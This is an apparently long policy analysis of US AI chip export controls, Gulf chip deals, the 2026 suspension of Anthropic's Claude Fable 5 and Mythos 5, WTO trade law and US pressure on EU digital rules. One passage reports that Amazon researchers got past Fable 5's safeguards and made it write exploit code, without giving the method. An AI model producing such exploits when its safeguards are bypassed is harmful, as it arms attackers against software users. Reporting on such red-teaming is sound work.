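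Large data-centre companies could apply for approval in advance. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025), a company from the United States or certain allied countries could get a single authorisation to build data centres anywhere except in countries under an arms embargo. It had to keep at least 75 per cent of its controlled chips in the United States and partner countries, and a further limit of 7 per cent applied to chips it put elsewhere. Companies from other countries could get permission for specified places up to a specified size. The programme also took account of who owned the building, who guarded it, who ran its computer security and who could use the machines.

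The Diffusion Rule covered model weights as well as chips. According to Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025), exporters would have needed a licence for the weights of a closed model trained with 10²⁶ operations or more. Officials would normally have approved exports to the listed allies and refused them elsewhere. The control also covered some models trained abroad with American chips, but not open-weight models.

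Executive Order 14110 used the same threshold for its reporting duty, through which the government learned that someone was training a powerful model. The export control only restricted which countries could receive the finished weights.

Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher export controls, new license exceptions aim to protect AI* (2025) summarises the Diffusion Rule as giving access to those who accepted "safety and security mitigations". But the conditions in the other law firms' accounts concern where the chips and weights are, who can access them and how much a country receives. A middle-group country's default limit would not have depended on its AI safety laws.

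Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the Diffusion Rule, but the Trump administration announced that month that it would not enforce the rule. The Bureau left the older controls on China in place. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* reports that the Bureau also warned data centres about training models for Chinese companies. The Bureau treated this work as a sign of possible military or weapons use, and foreign companies that did it could face export restrictions themselves. The formal repeal in November 2026 ended the rule's country limits, its approvals for data-centre companies and its control on model weights.

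### Deals with the Gulf states

The Trump administration also prepared a replacement with its own tiers, but withdrew the draft in March 2026. Meanwhile, it dealt with some large buyers separately. In November 2025, the Commerce Department allowed two companies, G42 in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Humain in Saudi Arabia, to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips each. It required both to meet security and reporting conditions.

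If each of those chips scores 54,000 TPP, the figure National Law Review gives for Nvidia's B300 processor, 35,000 of them total about 1.9 billion TPP. So a single Gulf company could receive more than twice what the Diffusion Rule would have allowed a whole middle-group country by default.

In July 2026, the United States published a rule giving the UAE more favourable terms. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) reports that officials now presume they will approve the licences the UAE still needs. According to Holland & Knight, transactions that involve only certain preapproved companies need no licence. Singapore's companies have no presumption of approval and have to argue each case.

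The two governments may have bargained over these terms, but the terms are set out in an American rule, which the United States can amend alone. Supply is conditional on buyers meeting requirements at home. Those requirements protect the chips, and the law firms do not mention the UAE's rules on AI safety as a reason for its better treatment.

### Agreements on lists and supply chains

The Wassenaar Arrangement is an older example of an agreement between states on sensitive goods. Forty-two countries take part, including the United States, Japan, the Netherlands and Russia, but not China. Since 1996, they have agreed on lists of weapons and of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Each state writes the lists into its own law and decides whether to grant an export licence. The arrangement is not a treaty, and no common body can overrule a national decision.

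This is close to the division of labour in a pure flow agreement. The participants agree on which goods deserve attention, and each decides how to regulate the use of those goods at home. But they change the lists by consensus, so any participant can block an addition. A government that wants to quickly introduce a new control on AI chips has good reason to act alone or with a few allies, as the United States has done.

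Because each participant licenses exports at its own discretion, one can sell what another refuses. This matters less for AI chips, because the United States applies its rules to many products made abroad with American technology. When the Bureau repealed the Diffusion Rule, it kept the worldwide reach of its rule on foreign-made products. A chip made in Taiwan and installed in a server from a third country can therefore still need an American licence.

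Pax Silica, the US-led grouping behind the San Francisco Declaration of November 2026, is a newer kind of agreement. It began in December 2025 with a non-binding declaration on secure supply chains for AI, from minerals to chips and data centres. Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Israel, Australia and the United Kingdom were among the first to sign, and the UAE, Qatar and India joined early in 2026. The founding declaration covers investment, reliable supply and the protection of sensitive technology, but sets no standard for testing AI models.

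Membership has not protected these countries from unilateral controls. Singapore signed in 2025 and was on the list of five risky destinations a year later. The November rule is meant to stop Chinese companies from designing their own chips and ordering them from foreign factories, and it makes it harder for chip designers outside a group of trusted countries to have advanced chips made. Holland & Knight warns that the rule will immediately disrupt Israeli designers unless they already have American approval. Because the declaration is non-binding, a government that hoped to exchange cooperation on supply chains for secure access to chips would want a firmer promise.

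### How many chips escape

Chip controls can keep careless or hostile actors from getting dangerous models only if the chips stay where the rules allow them. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, estimated in 2025 that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because analysts have no sales records from smugglers and have to work from known cases, resale offers and trade figures.

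If the median estimate is right and the smuggled chips were all H100s, China received in one year about 185 times as much computing power as covered companies may now rent from one data centre without a licence. The comparison is rough because smuggled chips vary in power and may be spread among many buyers.

Trade figures are weak evidence of smuggling because they do not show what happens after a chip arrives. Imports into Malaysia rise by the same amount whether a data centre there installs the chips for local companies, rents them to a Chinese customer or secretly sends them on to China. National Law Review suggests that both renting and smuggling contributed to the rise in South-East Asian imports, but argues that there was little reason to smuggle chips when renting them appeared to be legal. If that is right, the limit on renting may push some customers back towards smugglers.

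There is even less public evidence on rented compute. Data centre operators know their direct customers, but a customer may be a shell company or may be training a model for somebody else. The new licence applications and customer checks should give American officials more information, but host governments will not necessarily see it. The monthly reports on the five countries will cover only deliveries to American-owned companies there.

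Politicians have so far responded more to individual scandals than to measurements. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls the November rule the first policy response to the scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. The Vanguard USA, citing TechCrunch, reports that he had resigned days earlier amid allegations about a Chinese spy linked to a customer called Megaspeed.

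The quantities involved are also small enough to be hard to police. The 758 H100s that exceed the threshold fit in 95 servers, which an ordinary commercial data centre can house.

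## Agreements on access to AI models

American chip rules affect who can train a frontier model, but most governments do not plan to train one. They want their hospitals, banks and companies to use existing models, and some also want to test those models. The United States had no working licensing system for model access in 2026. Access depended on what developers chose to offer and on orders and requests that the US government could issue without notice.

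### What a supplier can take back

The most common way to use a model is through an online service. The developer runs the model on machines it controls and can close an account, block a country or stop the whole service within hours. Customers receive the model's answers but never see its weights, architecture or source code, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out. A government with an account can ask dangerous questions and record the replies, but it learns only how the service behaves that day, because the developer can change the filters at any time. When a filter blocks a request to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, an older model answers instead, so a tester who overlooked the notice of the switch would be studying the wrong model.

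A state, or a company in it, may instead hold a copy of the weights. The supplier can withhold later versions or technical help, but it cannot reliably take the copy back. The holder's government can test the model for as long as it likes, run it without filters, and retrain it to see what a malicious user could turn it into. The government still needs reports from the developer to learn about the training data or accidents during the developer's internal use.

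Finally, a developer may give a government institute temporary access before release. Testers can learn more this way than through an ordinary account. In June 2026, Anthropic offered the US government early access to its models and their safeguards, with Anthropic engineers working beside the testers. A developer can end such a trial or withhold its next model. The testers keep what they have learned, but that knowledge becomes less useful with each new release.

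### Nineteen days without Fable 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners who defend computer systems. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), testers from the company, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private organisations spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable 5's safeguards before the launch.

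On the evening of 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and that the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time. The company therefore switched both models off for everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model. The law firm warned that the shutdown could also interrupt other companies' products, since some automatically send requests to the newest model.

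The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out both sides' accounts. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said the method made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic called the method narrow and the vulnerabilities minor. It later said every model it tested, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could produce the same exploit. Anthropic had an interest in that finding, and the government did not publish its own evidence.

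The Commerce Department partly relented on 26 June. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, quoted in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026), let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 without a licence to a list of organisations and their foreign employees. Anthropic's own foreign employees could also use it again. The list included more than 100 US institutions, according to *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026). The letter did not release Fable 5 (Gold, *US government allows Anthropic limited release of AI model*), so for a few days nobody could use this public version, which had more safeguards than Mythos 5.

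The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. By then, the company had trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's method in over 99 per cent of cases but also rejects more harmless requests. The AZB's *Anthropic Export Controls* reports that the department reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if circumstances changed or if Anthropic broke its security commitments.

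Unlike the chip rules, the order concerned what a model could do, but only the American developer could satisfy its conditions, so a foreign government could not have ended the shutdown sooner by passing a safety law or guarding its data centres better. The order protected people in countries without AI safety rules if the danger was real, but if officials misjudged it, those countries lost a useful model and had no procedure for objecting. The European Commission could only warn that the controls "should not be discriminatory", as HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* reports.

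The White House put pressure on OpenAI as well as Anthropic. It asked OpenAI to limit its forthcoming GPT-5.6 to a few government-approved partners, according to *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026). OpenAI said it didn't want this to become the normal procedure.

### When an answer counts as an export

An agreement on model access would have to define what crosses the border, which American law does not settle. Rozenshtein, a law professor, distinguishes between controls on a model's weights, its answers and its remote use. Export law fits the weights best, because they contain the technology itself. But the weights of an online model stay on the developer's servers, so a control on weights alone would not affect customers abroad. It would mostly restrict foreign employees, including researchers the company needs to repair its safeguards.

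Some of a model's answers might also count as controlled technology, because the regulations cover information necessary to develop or use certain items, such as equipment for cyberattacks. A recipe or a translation plainly would not count. To ban all foreign use, the government has to argue either that using a model is itself an export or that the model's filters are too weak to block the controlled information.

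Bloomberg published the June order on 16 June. Officials had issued it under a power to tell a single company by letter that it needs a licence. Just Security notes that such letters had been sent before, but none as broad. According to Harvard Law Review, the order cited a regulation on military-intelligence uses by a defined group of countries, including Russia and China, yet it covered foreigners from all countries. The Commerce Department could in principle have added the models to its list of controlled items instead, but the category for model weights came from the AI Diffusion Rule, which the administration had already abandoned.

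For people inside the United States, the order relied on the concept of a "deemed export". When a company releases controlled technology to a foreigner in the country, the law treats this as an export to that person's home country. If a French engineer on a temporary visa in California asked Mythos 5 to check some code, Anthropic would be exporting to France under the order, even though the question and answer never left the state.

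Harvard Law Review argues that answering a user's question probably does not "release" a model. In 2016, the Bureau of Industry and Security explained that potential access to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. The Commerce Department might argue that users can extract a model's abilities through distillation, but the deemed-export rule excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the human-readable source code from it. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation hardly makes a model's answers a controlled release.

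On 23 June, Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court, and the department lifted the controls a week later. The November rule on rented chips did not settle the question either, because whether it applies depends on where the chips are. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the supplier of a data centre in Norway could need a licence if a local firm used enough American chips there to run a model for a Chinese company. An American firm could serve the same customer from a server in Virginia without triggering the rule.

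Governments would also have to agree on when a model is dangerous enough to control. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, describes two approaches. A government can restrict a model only if it gives an adversary something that other available models do not, which was the basis of Anthropic's defence. Or it can restrict any model with a sensitive capability, even if other available models have it too. The second approach is easier to administer, because officials need not know what every rival model can do, but it could cover nearly every frontier model. Hoefer finds serious arguments for both, since nobody can recall a capability once it has spread. States that took different approaches could disagree about whether to withhold Fable 5 even if they agreed on the facts about it.

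### The "trusted partners" proposal

Three days after the June order, G7 leaders met in Evian, France. Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* reports that delegates discussed exempting a limited number of "trusted partners" from the ban on foreign users. They raised the idea mainly with Lutnick, around the opening dinner. According to The Jerusalem Post's *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*, the partners would use the models to strengthen defences against cyberattacks by rivals such as China.

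A diplomat told Reuters that the partners could be countries or companies. The choice would matter to domestic regulators. A partner government could have its own testers examine the model and then decide which banks or hospitals could use it. A partner bank could receive Mythos 5 on terms agreed with Anthropic and Washington, even if its regulator had never seen the model. Before the June order, Anthropic had given Mythos to selected organisations in more than 15 countries, but no European bank had it, and the EU was still seeking access to study it.

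In the press accounts, diplomats did not say what conditions a country would have to meet to become a partner, such as keeping the model secure, screening its users or adopting safety rules. One said in advance that the leaders would make no statement on the scheme. The Straits Times' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* reports that in their joint statement the leaders instead promised closer coordination and asked officials and experts to study how frontier models might affect financial stability, productivity and jobs.

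French President Emmanuel Macron expected progress within weeks. He argued that broader access was in Washington's interest, because nobody would buy American AI if they feared a sudden shut-off, according to Japan Today's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*. As of December 2026, no G7 agreement on the scheme is publicly known. Lutnick's letter of 26 June used the phrase "trusted partners", but the partners that benefited were American institutions. Once Fable 5 was back online, other governments had less reason to press for an exemption, though they still had no assured access to the models with fewer safeguards.

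### How Britain lost and regained early access

The UK has built much of its AI safety policy on testing other countries' models. It set up the AI Security Institute in 2023, and leading developers let the institute test their models before release, though no law requires them to. Jackson (2024) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* that the two companies' first testing agreements with the US government were not legally binding either. But both companies are American, and in June the US government showed that it could take their models offline.

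On 1 September 2026, Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without giving it to the British institute. This was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release tests, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told the chair of a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had the model. He added that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release.

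Politico reported on 24 September that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the UK AI Security Institute until US agencies had examined them. An official said Washington wanted to secure American systems before partners received the models, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

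It is not certain that this request explains why Mythos 5.1 is missing, because Mint reports only that Anthropic appears to have followed it. The US official also said that the government had done this with every new frontier model. The British institute tested Astra before release, so either American testers examined Astra first or the policy was less consistent than the official suggested.

The companies could have refused the request, which was not an order. But in June, a single letter from the Commerce Department had led Anthropic to switch off its two newest models for everyone, so the company had good reason to cooperate. Foreign governments have difficulty challenging this kind of informal pressure because there is no published decision to contest.

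The Trump administration soon reversed the restriction, according to a Telegraph report of 11 October relayed in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The next day, the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute would keep its pre-release access to the most powerful models. Narayan had lobbied for the change, and he credited a summit with King Charles III for the breakthrough, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

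Narayan named Google's Gemini 4 Argon as one of the models being tested but gave no full list, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. The reported request involved two other companies, so it remains unclear whether the institute also received Mythos 5.1. Asked how long the access would last, Narayan said that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

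The UK had neither changed its laws nor broken an agreement. It lost access because another government wanted to test first, and it had no legal right to regain it. A law requiring the institute to test every frontier model would not have given it access to Mythos 5.1. Britain could have barred an untested model from its market, but Anthropic wasn't offering this one there. Someone elsewhere could still misuse the model to attack British hospitals and power companies. This counts against the fourth premise of the case for agreement at the border, that each state can apply its rules to the AI systems that affect its residents.

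A flow agreement could reduce this problem without setting a safety standard. For example, the United States might promise that British testers will receive each new model at least 30 days before its release, in return for strict security at the institute. Both governments could still decide what to do with the results. The promise would be most useful if it covered models that a developer releases only to American customers.

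### Why published weights escape

An agreement on access depends on the supplier being able to refuse it. Once a developer has published a model's weights, neither the developer nor its government can cut anyone off. Reddie gives this as the reason the AI Diffusion Rule's control on weights did not cover open-weight models.

Open models would also have narrowed that control for closed ones. According to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI*, the rule exempted any closed model less powerful than the most powerful open model, and measured power by the number of operations used in training. Suppose the best open model had been trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations. A closed model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ would have exceeded the rule's threshold of 10²⁶ but still needed no licence. Each more powerful open release would have exempted more closed models, even if its developer was in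 another country. The exemption makes sense if withholding a model achieves little once people can download something similar. Training operations are only a rough guide to whether two models are similar, because a model trained with less computing power may still be better at a dangerous task.

States that want to limit open weights therefore have to act before publication. They could agree that developers must test a model before publishing it, or must not publish one that fails certain tests. But this would be a common safety rule, and states sign flow agreements to avoid common safety rules. After publication, a state can punish people who misuse the model and forbid local companies to host it, but it cannot stop somebody abroad from running a copy.

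Open weights make governments' access to models for testing more secure. The British institute can examine an open model without asking permission, and no foreign official can withdraw it. But the institute may receive the model at the same time as everyone else, including people who want to misuse it.

### Possible restrictions in China

China is the main alternative source of advanced models, and many Chinese developers have published their models' weights, but there are signs that this may change. A July 2026 column in Business Standard cites press reports that China's Ministry of Commerce had met with major technology companies to examine whether and how to restrict exports of their best models, possibly by banning them. Chinese legal scholars had also discussed a law that might let the government limit frontier systems to the domestic market or withhold them from the public altogether.

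These second-hand reports of discussions do not establish that Beijing has decided on a ban. They give no threshold or starting date, and do not specify whether a restriction would cover online use, weights or both. The column does not settle the motive either. According to the column, trade restrictions in the name of security have often served economic nationalism. But China has used its cheaper models to extend its economic influence, so a decision to withhold them might reflect genuine security concerns.

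A Chinese ban would not remove weights that people abroad have already downloaded, though those copies would gradually fall behind newer models. The ban would also weaken the bargaining position of countries that develop no frontier models. In the earlier example, State B could refuse A's conditions because another country also sold chips. If the best Chinese models were no longer available abroad, a government that disliked Washington's terms would have to accept them or settle for a weaker model.

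## Legal freedom and practical freedom to set safety rules

A state is legally free to adopt a safety rule if no treaty it has joined forbids the rule. It is practically free if it can bear the response of other governments and companies. A state that depends on foreign chips and models may be legally free to regulate AI but still hesitate to do so. The case for agreement at the border assumes legal freedom in its first premise and practical freedom in its second.

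Suppose State C's safety assessment has a net benefit of 2 to C. If State A responds by withholding a model worth 1 to C, C still does better to keep the assessment. If the model is worth 5, C will probably drop the assessment, although its legal rights are unchanged. A state can also be free in practice but not in law if its rule breaks a treaty and nobody complains.

### What trade law requires of a safety rule

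Most states accepted limits on their domestic rules when they joined the WTO. Its General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) covers goods, such as chips and robots, and its General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS) covers services, which may include online access to a model. Under both, a government may not favour one member over another. It also may not favour its own companies over foreign ones, though for services this duty applies only in sectors the government has agreed to open.

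The Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade adds duties for governments that set product rules. Trager and colleagues explain in a legal appendix that it lets governments set requirements to make products safe, protect national security or prevent deception. It relies heavily on international standards as the basis for these requirements, so a government that writes its own test has more to justify than one that adopts an agreed test. It would apply to a household robot or a medical device that contains AI, but not to a chatbot that customers use online.

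Online services are a difficult case because governments wrote most of their lists of open sectors in the 1990s. Trager and colleagues call it debatable whether trade law applies to AI at all, but they assume it does because the WTO's Appellate Body has applied old promises to new technology. In 2009, for example, it ruled that China's promise to open the distribution of sound recordings covered music sold over the internet. In 2005, it found that the United States had opened its market to online gambling from Antigua, though the United States denied having promised this. A developer's government could similarly argue that an old promise on computer services covers frontier models.

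A rule that breaks one of these duties may still be lawful under an exception. Both GATT and GATS allow measures necessary to protect life or health, as long as they do not amount to arbitrary discrimination or a "disguised restriction on international trade". To decide whether a measure is necessary, WTO judges consider how important its aim is, how much it contributes to that aim, how much it restricts trade, and whether a less restrictive alternative is reasonably available.

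State C has no developer of its own, so its assessment burdens only foreign companies. That alone does not make it discriminatory if a local developer would face the same assessment. But suppose A's regulator has already run identical tests on a model and offers C the results. If C refuses to look at them and keeps the model off the market for six months, A can argue that C had a less restrictive alternative. C would be in a stronger position if it read the results and repeated only the tests it had reason to doubt. Trade law lets C decide how much risk to accept, but C may have to justify how it pursues that level of safety.

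A separate security exception lets a member take any action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests". It gives governments much more discretion than the health exception, though the treaties limit it to particular situations, such as war or another emergency in international relations. The United States maintains that each state judges for itself whether the exception applies, but WTO panels have claimed the power to review that judgment. The exception might cover a rule against models that help design pathogens, but it almost certainly would not cover a rule on hiring software.

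### Trade measures that enforce a standard

The same trade law applies when a government uses trade to make other countries adopt a safety standard. Trager and colleagues propose that states refuse to import goods made with AI from countries that an international body has not certified, and refuse to sell chips to those countries. They conclude that both measures appear at first sight to be compatible with trade law.

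In applying the necessity test, they consider the importance of the aim beyond doubt. The design of the controls determines whether they contribute to safety and whether a milder measure would be enough. They think the controls would probably pass if they are effective and follow an internationally agreed standard. Without such a standard, a government that enforced its own national rule in this way would have a much weaker case. A chip ban would also contribute little to safety if its target could buy equivalent chips elsewhere.

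An import ban raises a further problem, because two identical car parts may differ only in the AI that helped design them. Trager and colleagues say the exceptions arguably cover production methods as well as finished products. A dispute over shrimp partly supports this view. The United States had banned shrimp from countries it did not certify as protecting sea turtles from fishing nets. In 1998, the Appellate Body accepted the aim but found the ban unjustifiably discriminatory, partly because it required other countries to copy the American programme. The ban also shut out shrimp from uncertified countries even when the boat had used turtle-safe nets. The United States then agreed to accept programmes that worked about as well as its own, and in 2001 the Appellate Body upheld the revised ban.

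An AI certification scheme would therefore be less open to legal challenge if it accepted different national rules that achieve similar protection. Its treatment of companies is harder to defend because the proposed body certifies states rather than firms, so a careful developer in an uncertified state would lose its market just as a careless one would.

GATT also restricts export bans, so a ban on chip exports needs an exception. The security exception fits a ban aimed at a hostile army better than one aimed at a friendly state with weak AI laws. To justify a ban on exports to the friendly state, the exporting country would probably have to rely on the health exception and pass the necessity test.

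Winning a WTO case may not help a government much, because the losing side can appeal and leave the case unresolved. The Appellate Body has been unable to hear appeals since December 2019 because the United States blocked the appointment of new members. *Cambodia Joins WTO Appeal Arbitration Arrangement* (McLoone, 2026) reports that 62 participants, covering over 60 per cent of world trade, have joined a substitute appeal arrangement. The United States is not among them, so a country that lost American chips because of its AI law would have little prospect of a binding ruling. The United States would also have little prospect of one if it complained about that law.

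### Source code and alignment clauses

Some newer trade agreements limit what regulators can demand to see. The agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada, which took effect in July 2020, bars governments from demanding the source code of a foreign company's software, or algorithms expressed in that code, "as a condition for the import, distribution, sale or use of that software". Regulators and courts may still obtain both "for a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action, or judicial proceeding", if they protect them from disclosure.

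Under such a clause, C could demand a developer's code after an accident. It probably could not require every developer to hand over its code before launch, unless it could present each review as a specific examination. Testers learn most about a model by running it, so this limit matters less for AI than it might seem. The agreement doesn't mention model weights, which programmers do not write, so it is unclear whether the ban covers them. The CPTPP, a trans-Pacific trade agreement in effect since December 2018, has a narrower ban that covers only mass-market software and excludes critical infrastructure.

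The United States has gone further on export controls in the trade deals it has negotiated since 2025. In October 2025, it signed an Agreement on Reciprocal Trade with Malaysia. The blog charleshector (2025) quotes Article 5.2 as requiring Malaysia to "align with all unilateral export controls in force by the US". The official US summary, USTR's *The United States and Malaysia Reach an Agreement on Reciprocal Trade*, uses the milder phrase "cooperating on export controls". If the stronger wording applies to controls that the United States adopts later, Malaysia would have to help stop its data centres from renting advanced chips to Chinese companies without a licence.

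According to the same blog, Malaysia must also consult the United States before it signs a digital trade agreement with another country "that jeopardises essential US interests". A pact with the EU on testing AI services might require such consultation, though this would not give the United States a veto. Digital Policy Alert's *United States and Malaysia signed Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* notes a ban on customs duties for electronic transmissions. The ban would prevent Malaysia from taxing downloaded models at the border but would not stop it from testing them.

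Another clause could extend a US safety standard to Malaysia. In the text reproduced by The American Presidency Project, Malaysia promises to "coordinate and endeavor to align" its border measures on other countries' goods with measures that the United States may adopt. If Washington banned imports made with untested AI, Malaysia might have to try to do the same. The clause refers to taxes and other border measures against "regulatory arbitrage", so AI is a possible application but not its evident purpose.

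These clauses may not bind anyone yet. Cassidy Levy Kent's *The US–Malaysia Agreement* (2025) noted three days after the signing that the agreement had not yet entered into force, and Global Trade Alert (2025) lists no implementation date. Malaysians have nevertheless worried about what their government accepted. A Q&A from the trade ministry, MITI, opens with several questions about whether the agreement undermines the country's sovereignty and neutrality.

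A similar deal with Thailand is also unfinished. McLoone (2026) reports in *US, Thailand Reach Agreement On Reciprocal Trade Deal* that President Trump and Thailand's prime minister signed an agreement on 17 November 2026 on a trade deal they expected to finalise within weeks. Two days later, the American licence requirement for advanced chips sent to Thailand and Malaysia took effect, although both countries had been willing to sign trade deals.

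The first premise therefore holds in a limited form. WTO law allows a government to set strict safety rules if it can justify them. The source-code bans remove one regulatory tool, and the Malaysian agreement mainly restricts freedom over exports and future trade deals.

### What Washington has openly asked of the EU

A demand is documented when an official names the rule and states the consequence. By that test, the United States has repeatedly used trade to press for changes in European digital law. In mid-2025, Trump was threatening a 50 per cent tariff on all EU exports, while the EU insisted on keeping its technology rules out of the talks, according to the Washington Examiner's *EU tech rules off limits in Trump trade deal*. The two sides reached a trade deal in late July. A month later, Euronews (2025) reported a new tariff threat over the treatment of American technology companies,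 which cast doubt on the deal.

The clearest offer came in November 2025, when US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the EU could have a "cool steel and aluminum" agreement if it rolled back its technology rules, according to Bloomberg's *EU Rejects US Demand to Ease Tech Rules for Lower Steel Tariffs* (2025). American tariffs on both metals were then 50 per cent. Teresa Ribera, a vice-president of the European Commission, rejected the offer.

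*Բրյուսելը հակադարձում է Թրամփի տեխնոլոգիական սպառնալիքներին* (2026), on the Armenian site mitk.am, reports that in June 2026 the US State Department called the EU's plans for technological independence protectionist and recommended deregulation and cooperation on AI and chips. It also argued that the trade deal obliged the EU to remove non-tariff barriers. An EU delegation was in Washington that week to plan a technology dialogue, whose expected subjects included frontier models, chip supply and cybersecurity, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026). On 1 July, the day after the Commerce Department lifted its controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, European Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier welcomed further talks on access to Mythos but said "our sovereign legislation is not up for negotiation".

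Regnier's statement shows that the EU was willing to refuse the demands in public, but European officials may still consider American reactions when they draft a law or decide whom to fine. The demands also concern AI safety less than they might appear to. Mondaq's *The EU’s Upcoming Tech Sovereignty Regulations Could Further Disrupt US-EU Trade Negotiations* says that Washington objects most to the Digital Markets Act, which restrains dominant technology companies, and the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, neither of which is mainly a law on frontier models.

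American officials urged other countries to avoid the European approach to AI at a G20 summit on innovation in September 2026, according to Axios' *EU tech chief* (2026). This was persuasion, so other governments remained free to disagree. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's technology chief, replied that the United States was arriving at many of the same safeguards.

The US government can still use tariffs to pressure other countries, although the Supreme Court ruled Trump's earlier global tariffs illegal (The Star, *Trump’s new US tariff wall shakes up winners, losers lineup*, 2026). In November 2026, the administration announced new tariffs on 14 trading partners under Section 301, a law that allows penalties for unfair trade practices. It gave excess industrial capacity as the reason, according to The News International's *Which Asian nations have reached trade agreements with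 Trump?* (2026). But it has also opened Section 301 investigations into digital services taxes, and according to Mondaq, a finding of discrimination would give it wide scope to restrict trade with the EU.

A trade deal may not end the pressure either. Japan promised 550 billion dollars of investment in return for a tariff ceiling of 15 per cent. Washington now says it could raise the rate to 20 per cent if Japan falls short of its commitments, according to *Status of Asian nations' trade talks with Trump* (2026).

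Another documented threat is the MATCH Act, a bill before the US Congress that would make allies tighten export controls on chipmaking machines or face American restrictions. The Dutch company ASML would lose sales in China. The Straits Times' *EU urges US against move to restrict chip sales* reports that the EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, responded that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed". Euronews' *EU pushes back against US bid to dictate China trade policy* (2026) reports that he also said there was "no leakage" under the EU's own controls. The bill would not change the EU's AI safety laws, but it would reduce the EU's control over its own exports.

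### Pressure that analysts infer

Dependence can influence a government without any threat. The Atlantic Council's *Transatlantic cooperation on AI and national security* argues that commitments Europe made to avoid higher US tariffs and export controls will continue to shape its AI policy unless it becomes more united. These include promises to buy large volumes of American AI chips and to invest hundreds of billions of euros in the United States. The promises exist, but their influence on any particular safety rule is the analysts' inference. A government might weaken an AI bill because it fears Washington or because its own companies lobbied it.

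Some EU countries worried about their freedom to regulate when the United States proposed turning Pax Silica into a wider economic security pact. The Euronews article *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026) lists vague definitions and a clash over the word "superintelligence" among their other concerns. Vague wording can restrict a regulator even if it forbids nothing, because a partner can later claim that a new law violates the spirit of the pact.

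The June shutdown of Anthropic's models is limited evidence of pressure on domestic law. The British government asked the White House for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web (2026). No account of the episode mentions a British law that Washington wanted changed in return, so the shutdown doesn't directly contradict the second premise. It does make later threats more believable, since every government has now seen how quickly access can stop.

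The EU has tried to use its law to gain access to models. In spring 2026, when Anthropic had not given EU institutions access to Mythos, Regnier said the Commission would "ensure to receive, if needed" such access once its AI Office's enforcement powers began in August, according to the IAPP. This kind of legal pressure works best against a company that wants European customers, because leaving a market of 450 million consumers would be expensive. A company might withhold its product from a small state that made the same demand.

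The second premise therefore looks strongest for large markets and weakest for small ones that buy most of their chips and models from one country. There is good evidence that the United States will penalise governments for digital laws it dislikes, but much less evidence that it has penalised them for requiring frontier model testing or accident reporting.

### Whether independence restores freedom

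Switching between the four largest chip designers leaves a buyer dependent on the US government, because all four are American. Chinese chips would offer a real alternative, but the buyer would then depend on China's export policy, and the United States might respond with restrictions of its own.

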